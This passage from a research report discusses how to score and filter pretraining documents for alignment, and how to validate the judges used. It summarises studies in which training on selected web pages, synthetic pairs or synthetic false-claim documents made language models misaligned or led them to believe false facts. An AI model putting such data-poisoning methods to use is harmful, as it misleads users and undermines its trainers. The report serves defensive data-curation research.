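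These documents were also short. The almost 15 million good and bad synthetic documents contained about 11 billion tokens, or roughly 740 each on average. Most of the good ones, including their reasons for rejecting the bad option, would therefore probably fit in one 2,048-token sequence. The results may not apply to a book that describes a deception in chapter two and condemns it in chapter twenty.

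### Ranking web pages by what they activate

Researchers can look at what a text does inside a model instead of asking a judge about it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did this for the misbehaviour that can spread from narrow training on bad advice, as in Epifano's work in the previous section. They looked for persona features, which are patterns of a model's internal activity that correspond to a kind of character, such as a manipulator or a mocking cynic. Artificially strengthening one such feature made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time.

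They then asked which web pages activate these features. They sampled a million pages, spread equally over 24 topics, and calculated each page's average activation over all its tokens:

Z(y) = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_T) / T,

where aₜ is the feature's activation on token t of page y and T is the page's length in tokens. They preferred the mean to the maximum because it reflects the relevance of the whole page, while a single token can determine the maximum.

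The formula is a token-weighted mean, so each passage affects a document's score in proportion to its share of the tokens. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 on every token of Page A's seventh passage and 0 elsewhere, giving the page a mean of 0.5. A page consisting only of that passage would score 5, and a 20,000-token report containing it would score 0.1. The ranking is therefore good at finding pages with a pervasive theme, but it would be poor at finding one bad passage in a book. The top pages included descriptions of villains, accounts of domination and sarcastic opinion pieces.

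Vetter and colleagues also tested whether the top pages could cause misalignment. They selected 1,000 pages for each of three features and wrote a matching user request for each page. After tidying up the pages, they trained finished chat models on the pairs. At most 4.6 per cent of the answers were misaligned, and in that case 32 per cent of the answers were incoherent. They then had a language model write new requests and answers inspired by the same pages. Training on these synthetic pairs produced up to 10.8 per cent misaligned answers, with only 5 per cent incoherent.

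The subject matter contributed to this result. In one model, synthetic pairs inspired by the selected pages led to 10.4 per cent misaligned answers, compared with 4.0 per cent for pairs inspired by random pages. But subject matter alone wasn't enough, since human-written pages on the same themes didn't reliably have the effect. The difference could come from the question-and-answer format or from the phrasing typical of language models, and the experiments don't show which.

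Human-written text may still be harmful. Vetter and colleagues trained a finished chat model on 1,000 web pages, which is very different from pretraining, and they lacked the computing budget to test adding or removing the pages during pretraining. Tice and colleagues found that removing ordinary web text about AI reduced misaligned choices. Recording a text's format separately from its alignment score is a sensible precaution, because it lets a team treat an assistant's bad answer differently from a page about a villain.

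### Claims that a document marks as false

A judge that reads a whole document will usually give credit for a disclaimer. The most direct test of whole-document scoring is whether a disclaimer also affects what a model learns from the document. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how deeply models believe false claims from their training text in *Believe It or Not*. For each claim, they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible news to blatant errors, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

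The models often used the claims in related tasks and defended them when another model argued against them, though blatant errors were easier to dislodge. Disclaimers at the top of the documents weakened belief only in the blatant errors, but telling the models to pretend prevented belief.

For plausible claims, then, a whole-document judge could be badly wrong, giving a good score because of the disclaimer even though the model learned the claim anyway. Scoring the passage in isolation would better predict what the model learns in this case. The result also casts doubt on whether a single content warning at the top of a compilation works, even when the warning and the bad text are in the same training sequence.

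A refutation differs from the documents in the disclaimer test, where nearly everything below the notice supported the claim. An article that quotes a claim once and spends two pages explaining why it is wrong contains many more tokens rejecting the claim than endorsing it. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research in which models resolved conflicts in their training data by how often a claim appeared or how trustworthy its source looked. If that holds for values, the amount of text on each side matters more than the presence of a disclaimer. A judge could therefore report the share of relevant tokens that support the rejection, and a team could ignore one-line notices.

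What a model can repeat from its training documents may again be a poor guide to how it acts. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents about capital cities. When asked directly, the models gave the false answer at least 95.8 per cent of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, training on the false documents rather than truthful ones increased choices that matched the false answers by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

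Their second experiment concerned misleading Facebook posts about arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Misleading wording about arrests led models to claim that people had been arrested for arson, even when the training text gave the uninflated figure of 24. Checking the figures would have missed the impression that the models picked up from the wording. An alignment rubric that scores only the accuracy of each statement has the same weakness.

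### Labels instead of removal

Removal and masking are both meant to keep the model from learning to write the bad passage. Another approach keeps the passage and puts a marker in front of it. For example, a program might insert one marker before passages that score below 3 and another before the rest. The model learns to predict each passage given its marker, and whoever uses the model then supplies the marker for higher-scoring passages.

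Work by Korbak and colleagues in 2023 is an early example of building human preferences into pretraining. Rathi and Radford group it with *Safety Pretraining* among methods that add control tokens for toxicity or condition training on human feedback. Labels can apply to whole documents, but they suit mixed documents mainly because a program can change the label between passages.

The next table applies the options to Page A.

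| Treatment of the seventh passage | Available as context for later text | Trained as output | Good tokens lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | yes | yes | 0 |
| Remove the whole page | no | no | 3,600 |
| Replace it with placeholders | no | no | 0 |
| Mask its loss | yes | no | 0 |
| Label it as bad | yes | yes, after the label | 0 |

Some evidence suggests that models hold beliefs less firmly when they learn them from tagged text. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports training models on documents that assumed a false fact was true, each preceded by a tag containing that fact. The models learned to predict the document but not the tag. They believed the fact more strongly than an untrained model given it in a prompt, but gave it up more easily under pressure than models given ordinary document training. If so, labels might help limit the influence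 of bad text. But the tagged training used only about 200 to 500 documents per fact, compared with 10,000 for the ordinary training, so the tag may not explain the difference.

Slocum and colleagues also put a short tag before every synthetic document and left it out of the loss. Without the tag and the added web pages, their models brought up the false claims in answer to unrelated questions. With both, the models did this less readily but still asserted the claims when the subject came up. The tag had no meaning such as "false" or "bad", so a contrast between good and bad labels might work better. But the model still learns to write the bad passage, and anyone who can supply the "bad" label can ask for more like it.

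Label placement also has to account for how documents are cut into sequences. If a 20,000-token document is cut into 2,048-token sequences, a single label at the top will be missing from nine of the ten. Repeating a one-token label before each 400-token passage adds only 50 tokens, and each cut then separates the rest of at most one passage from its label. The software can repeat that label at the start of the new sequence if the passage scores and positions are still on record.

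## How can a scoring scheme be tested before it is used on a whole corpus?

Even a well-chosen scoring unit gives bad results if the judge misreads passages or the rule for combining scores misrepresents the document. A small team can find many of these failures with under 200 labelled documents, a few weeks of reading and several thousand judge calls.

### Drawing and labelling a sample

The team can sort documents into four types (articles, fiction, comment threads and compilations) and three length bands (up to 2,000 tokens, 2,000 to 8,000, and 8,000 to 30,000), then draw 15 from each of the 12 combinations, for a test sample of 180. A simple random sample works badly because most web pages are short and few contain anything about how AI systems behave. Half of the 180 documents are threads and compilations, probably a far larger share than in the corpus, but schemes are most likely to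 give different scores to these documents.

Bad passages are rare too. If one document in a hundred contains one, 180 random documents will contain about two. About half of each group should therefore come from documents flagged by a deliberately oversensitive prompt. The other half should be random, since only random documents can reveal what the prompt misses. The team also needs to record each document's chance of selection, so that it can weight the results to represent the whole corpus. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used an oversensitive prompt to find candidates for five kinds of harm, including hate and self-harm. The prompt narrowed a million random web pages to about 50,000, from which the team built a labelled set of 491 pages, with some unrelated pages for variety.

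Two people then score each whole document from 0 to 10, and two others score every passage while seeing the passages around it. Using different people keeps an overall impression from influencing the passage labels. If documents in the three bands average 1,000, 4,000 and 15,000 tokens, the sample has 1.2 million tokens, or about 900,000 words. At 250 words a minute, that is 60 hours of reading per person. A 100,000-token book would add five hours, so a team that plans to score books has time to include only a few in the sample.

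The labellers need training as well as a rubric. In a pilot reported in *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025), some labellers partly misunderstood the task despite having written guidelines.

### Comparing the schemes

The team scores the sample under each scheme. Each scheme should get the threshold at which it removes the same share of the corpus's tokens. A shared threshold would be unfair because the minimum of several passage scores is almost always lower than their mean. Ali and colleagues use percentiles for a similar reason. Their classifiers, distilled from three different judges, ranked documents similarly (correlations above 0.87), but one gave consistently higher scores than the others. To avoid testing a threshold on the documents used to choose it, the team can set it on four-fifths of the sample, test it on the rest, and rotate until every document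 has been used for testing.

Three results matter for each length band:

- Rank agreement is Spearman's correlation between the scheme's scores and people's document scores. It is 1 if both put the documents in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.
- The miss rate is the share of documents that people would remove and the scheme keeps.
- The false-removal rate is the share of documents that people would keep and the scheme removes.

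A sample this small reveals only large differences. If a band has 20 bad documents and a scheme misses four, the miss rate is 20 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 6 to 44 per cent. That is precise enough to identify a prefix scheme that misses most bad passages in long documents, but not to show which of two good schemes is better.

A team with human scores for both passages and whole documents can also tell whether an error comes from the aggregation rule or the judge. The team first applies the rule to people's passage scores. If the result disagrees with people's document scores, the rule is unsuitable, however good the judge is. The team then substitutes the judge's passage scores, and any further disagreement comes from the judge. For example, suppose people give Page A, which has one bad passage, a 4 overall. The mean of their two lowest passage scores matches that,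 but the mean of all their passage scores (7.1) and the minimum (1) do not.

### Documents, passages and judge runs

Passage scores vary because documents differ (variance σ_D²), passages within a document differ (σ_P²), and a judge may score the same passage differently each time (σ_E²).

To estimate the variance between documents (σ_D²), between passages within a document (σ_P²) and between judge runs on the same passage (σ_E²), the team can take five random passages from each of 60 documents and run the judge three times on each passage, which takes 900 calls. The observed variance between runs on the same passage estimates σ_E². The variance between passage averages within a document estimates σ_P² + σ_E²/3, and the variance between document averages estimates σ_D² + σ_P²/5 + σ_E²/15. If these three observed variances are 1, 4.33 and 2.87, then σ_E² = 1, σ_P² = 4 and σ_D² = 2. The judge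 has to run more than once per passage because a single run can't separate judge noise from real differences between passages. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which analyses benchmarks scored by language models, uses three runs for the same reason.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between the things a team wants to compare. If the team compares documents by the mean of n random passages, each scored k times, it is

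σ_D² / (σ_D² + σ_P²/n + σ_E²/(nk)).

If the team compares single passages, differences between passages are part of what it wants to measure, and the intraclass correlation is

(σ_D² + σ_P²) / (σ_D² + σ_P² + σ_E²/k).

The table compares the example above, where documents are mixed and the judge is steady, with a case where documents are more uniform and the judge is noisy. Both cases have σ_D² = 2.

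| What the team measures, and how | Mixed documents, steady judge (σ_P² = 4, σ_E² = 1) | Uniform documents, noisy judge (σ_P² = 1, σ_E² = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Document, from one passage scored once | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Document, from one passage scored four times | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Document, from four passages scored once each | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Passage, scored once | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Passage, scored four times | 0.96 | 0.75 |

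When four calls are available to estimate a document's mean score, scoring four passages once each is better than scoring one passage four times, because new passages average out variation both between passages and between runs. Extra runs help when the judge is noisy and the decision concerns a particular passage, as under a minimum rule. They also help with short documents whose passages have all been scored. Education researchers plan tests in a similar way. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) divides the variance in essay scores among writers, tasks and raters to help decide how many tasks and raters an exam needs.

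A judge can be wrong even when the intraclass correlation is high, because an error it repeats on every run, such as misreading the same irony, counts as a real difference between passages. Repeated runs with one prompt also don't measure the effect of its wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose between pairs of answers, and switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority choice in 25 per cent of the cases tested. The team should therefore repeat part of the study with a reworded rubric.

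The ratio also depends on how much the sampled answers vary. Yagubyan reports intraclass correlations of 0.58 and 0.77 for scores from 1 to 10 over 50 runs, but the answers were deliberately similar in quality, averaging 9.3 and 9.4, so there was little real difference for the judges to detect. In a simulation in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), a related reliability coefficient rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied, with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72 per cent.

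Zhu therefore objects to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which takes low reliability as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. This matters here because a sample enriched with mixed documents has an unusually large spread. A team should report all three variances and, as Zhu recommends, the judge's error rates in each direction against known labels. When Zhu tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on checking short science answers for required points, it accepted 10.4 per cent of the missing points and rejected only 0.1 per cent of those present. No reliability coefficient would reveal this leniency. Confidence intervals for these error rates should come from resampling whole documents, since passages from the same document tend to share errors.

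### Three cheap checks

These checks need few new human labels, because the team already knows how the score should respond.

The length check plots score against length, preferably using the first 5, 20 and 50 passages of long documents that people found uniformly good. Since the quality hardly changes across these excerpts, a clear trend points to a bias in the scheme. A plot of the whole corpus is easy to make, but a trend there may reflect real differences between long and short documents.

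The position check inserts a bad passage at the start, middle and end of the same good document. The passage should make sense on its own and go between paragraphs. A whole-document judge may well fail this check. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Llama 3 found harmful sentences most reliably in the first third of a 1,500-token input and least reliably in the last third. The researchers repeated each setting 128 times with different sentences. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and the inputs were unrelated sentences strung together, so a current judge reading real documents may behave differently.

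The joining check combines two documents with known scores into one file, in both orders. Each document should have its own title, or the judge may read one as a comment on the other. Joining a relevant document to an irrelevant one also tests the "not applicable" rule, because the irrelevant document shouldn't change the score.

The next table gives the expected results. In the position check, a 20,000-token document has 49 passages that score 8 and one that scores 1. In the joining check, a 3,000-token document scores 8 throughout and a 1,000-token document that praises deception scores 2 throughout. Schemes that read excerpts are assumed to average what they read.

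| Scheme | More of the same text | Bad passage at start, middle, end | Joined, good first / bad first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-weighted mean | level | 7.9, 7.9, 7.9 | 6.5 / 6.5 |
| Minimum | level, or falling because of judge error | 1, 1, 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Maximum | level, or rising because of judge error | 8, 8, 8 | 8 / 8 |
| First 512 tokens | level | 2.5, 8, 8 | 8 / 2 |
| First and last 2,048 tokens, higher score kept | level, or slightly higher once there are two excerpts | 8, 8, 8 | 8 / 8 |
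| Whole text in one call, with praise for deception capped at 3 | level | 3, 3, 3 | 3 / 3 |

A scheme can give the expected results on these checks and still be unsuitable. One that keeps the higher of two excerpt scores passes the position check by scoring 8 all three times, because the bad passage never affects the score. The checks only show whether a scheme follows its rule, so the human labels are used to judge whether the rule is good.

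### Published validations

Ali and colleagues built one of the most carefully described human-labelled sets. They took 511 English documents that a model had already scored from 0 to 5 for educational value, with 100 at each level from 0 to 4 and the only 11 available at level 5. Three annotators from a pool of 15 labelled each document, and at least two of the three agreed on 78.5 per cent of documents. The researchers then machine-translated the set into 35 languages. The best judge's Spearman correlation with the human labels averaged 0.70 across these languages, and the three final distilled classifiers reached 0.72 to 0.75. The sample was balanced by score but not by length. Balancing by score gave it a wider spread of scores than a random sample would have, which probably raised these correlations.

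To test safety scoring, Mendu and colleagues had two experts label their 491 pages, separating pages that promote harm from pages that only discuss it. The experts' agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. GPT-4o with the team's prompt found 79 per cent of the harmful pages, and 87 per cent of the pages it flagged were harmful. These figures may be too high, because the team refined the prompt to do well on this dataset. With Gemini 2 Flash, the same prompt found only 55 per cent of the harmful pages, so a validation result applies only to the combination of judge and prompt that was tested. Many errors on hate and violence involved pages that only reported hateful statements.

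The same study comes closest to testing passage scoring against document labels. The researchers also ran the toxicity classifier Perspective on 500-character chunks and gave each page its highest chunk score. This method found 51 per cent of harmful pages with a precision of 80 per cent. But Perspective covers fewer kinds of harm than GPT-4o with the prompt, so the gap between their results is weak evidence about the effect of chunking. A cleaner comparison used one small model trained to read either 512 or 1,024 tokens. Doubling the input raised the share of harmful pages found from 79 to 81 per cent, but GPT-4o, not people, supplied the correct answers.

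Other projects checked less, or checked different units:

- The 726 lines that two people checked for *FinerWeb-10BT* came from only 50 documents. Across all nine text-quality labels, agreement with the model was 0.79 for one person and 0.60 for the other.
- Tice and colleagues used their 529 labelled documents to tune a keyword list, not to test a judge.
- *Safety Pretraining* held out part of a set of 10,000 annotated examples. It calls them expert-annotated but also mentions a prompt that generated the reference scores, so people may not have labelled them all.
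- For FinePDFs, Hugging Face chose its large judge by comparing candidates with Claude Sonnet 4's scores on 10,000 samples, and reports no human labels for the educational scores.

The value-detection datasets discussed earlier have human labels for arguments or single sentences. None has labels for both whole documents and the passages inside them, so they can't be used to distinguish a bad aggregation rule from a bad judge.

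### Why agreement with people is not enough

When scores select training data, they should be judged by how the resulting model behaves, which people may not predict well. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares ways of filtering web text, collected people's quality labels for 499 documents. The filter that agreed best with these labels had a ROC-AUC of about 82 per cent, meaning it ranked a good document above a bad one about 82 per cent of the time. Yet models trained on its selection scored 28.5 per cent on 22 general tasks, while other filters led to scores above 31 per cent.

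Filters can also help for reasons their designers didn't have in mind. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) studied classifiers that select web pages resembling a high-quality collection. Selection improved models' results on tasks but didn't necessarily make them better at predicting text from that collection. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), filtering for quality improved most kinds of question answering by 1 to 6 per cent, while filtering out toxic text made most of them worse. Hugging Face wrote a second, more detailed prompt for educational value, but the resulting filter gave nearly the same results as no filter.

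All of this concerns general ability. Alignment adds another problem, because people may give a low score to a document that describes deception and rejects it, even though such documents may have helped Tice and colleagues' models.

### What a training comparison needs

To compare scoring units, a team could train models on five versions of a corpus: unfiltered, filtered at random, and filtered by whole-document scores, prefix scores or the lowest passage score. The judge and rubric should stay the same. All four filters should remove the same number of tokens, and every model should train on the same total. Without the random version, the team couldn't tell whether it mattered which documents were removed.

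The versions must also differ enough. If two schemes each remove 5 per cent of the tokens and agree on four-fifths of them, each removes only 1 per cent that the other keeps. A corpus with many long, mixed documents would make the contrast larger, but the size of the effect would not then apply to ordinary web text.

The test should measure how models behave on questions that nobody used to write the rubric. Tice and colleagues asked each question in eight formats, with four small changes of wording and both orders of the answers, because these details can affect a model's choice. With the 1,503 questions in their textbook set and a misalignment rate of 40 per cent, the choice of questions alone gives an uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points either way. Small models may choose almost at random, so the team should also record the probability each model gives to the aligned answer. Ali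 and colleagues used answer probabilities on ordinary benchmarks to get smoother results.

Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 H100 hours to train each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models. If training time is proportional to parameters times tokens, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 27 billion tokens, the larger setting that Ali and colleagues used, would take about 285 hours. Five versions with three training runs each would take about 4,300 hours. Another option is to change only the last stage of training, since Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their good documents from the final 10 per cent of training. By the same arithmetic, this would take about 1,800 hours per run at their model size. However, their result concerned adding documents, not filtering them.

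Small comparisons may not predict results at larger scale. Ali and colleagues cite evidence that experiments of their size reliably predict which datasets will do better at larger scale. But *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that the unfiltered data eventually beat every filtered version. Both claims are about general ability rather than alignment. Training at two model sizes would at least show whether the gap in results between scoring units shrinks as models grow.

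### What to disclose

Readers can't interpret an alignment score without knowing how the team produced it. A report should state:

- the scoring unit, including how a program finds its boundaries
- the context shown to the judge, such as neighbouring passages, a title or a parent comment
- any truncation, with the limit in tokens and the part of the document kept
- the aggregation rule, including any rule in the rubric's wording and the treatment of irrelevant passages
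- the threshold, how the team chose it, and the share of documents and tokens removed
- the share of the corpus's text that the judge read
- the miss and false-removal rates by length band, with the number of labelled documents behind each

The share of text read should be calculated as the tokens the judge reads divided by all the tokens in the collection. If a collection contains a hundred 1,000-token pages and one 100,000-token book, and the judge reads only the first 512 tokens of each document, the average share read per document is 51 per cent, but the judge has read only 26 per cent of the collection's tokens.
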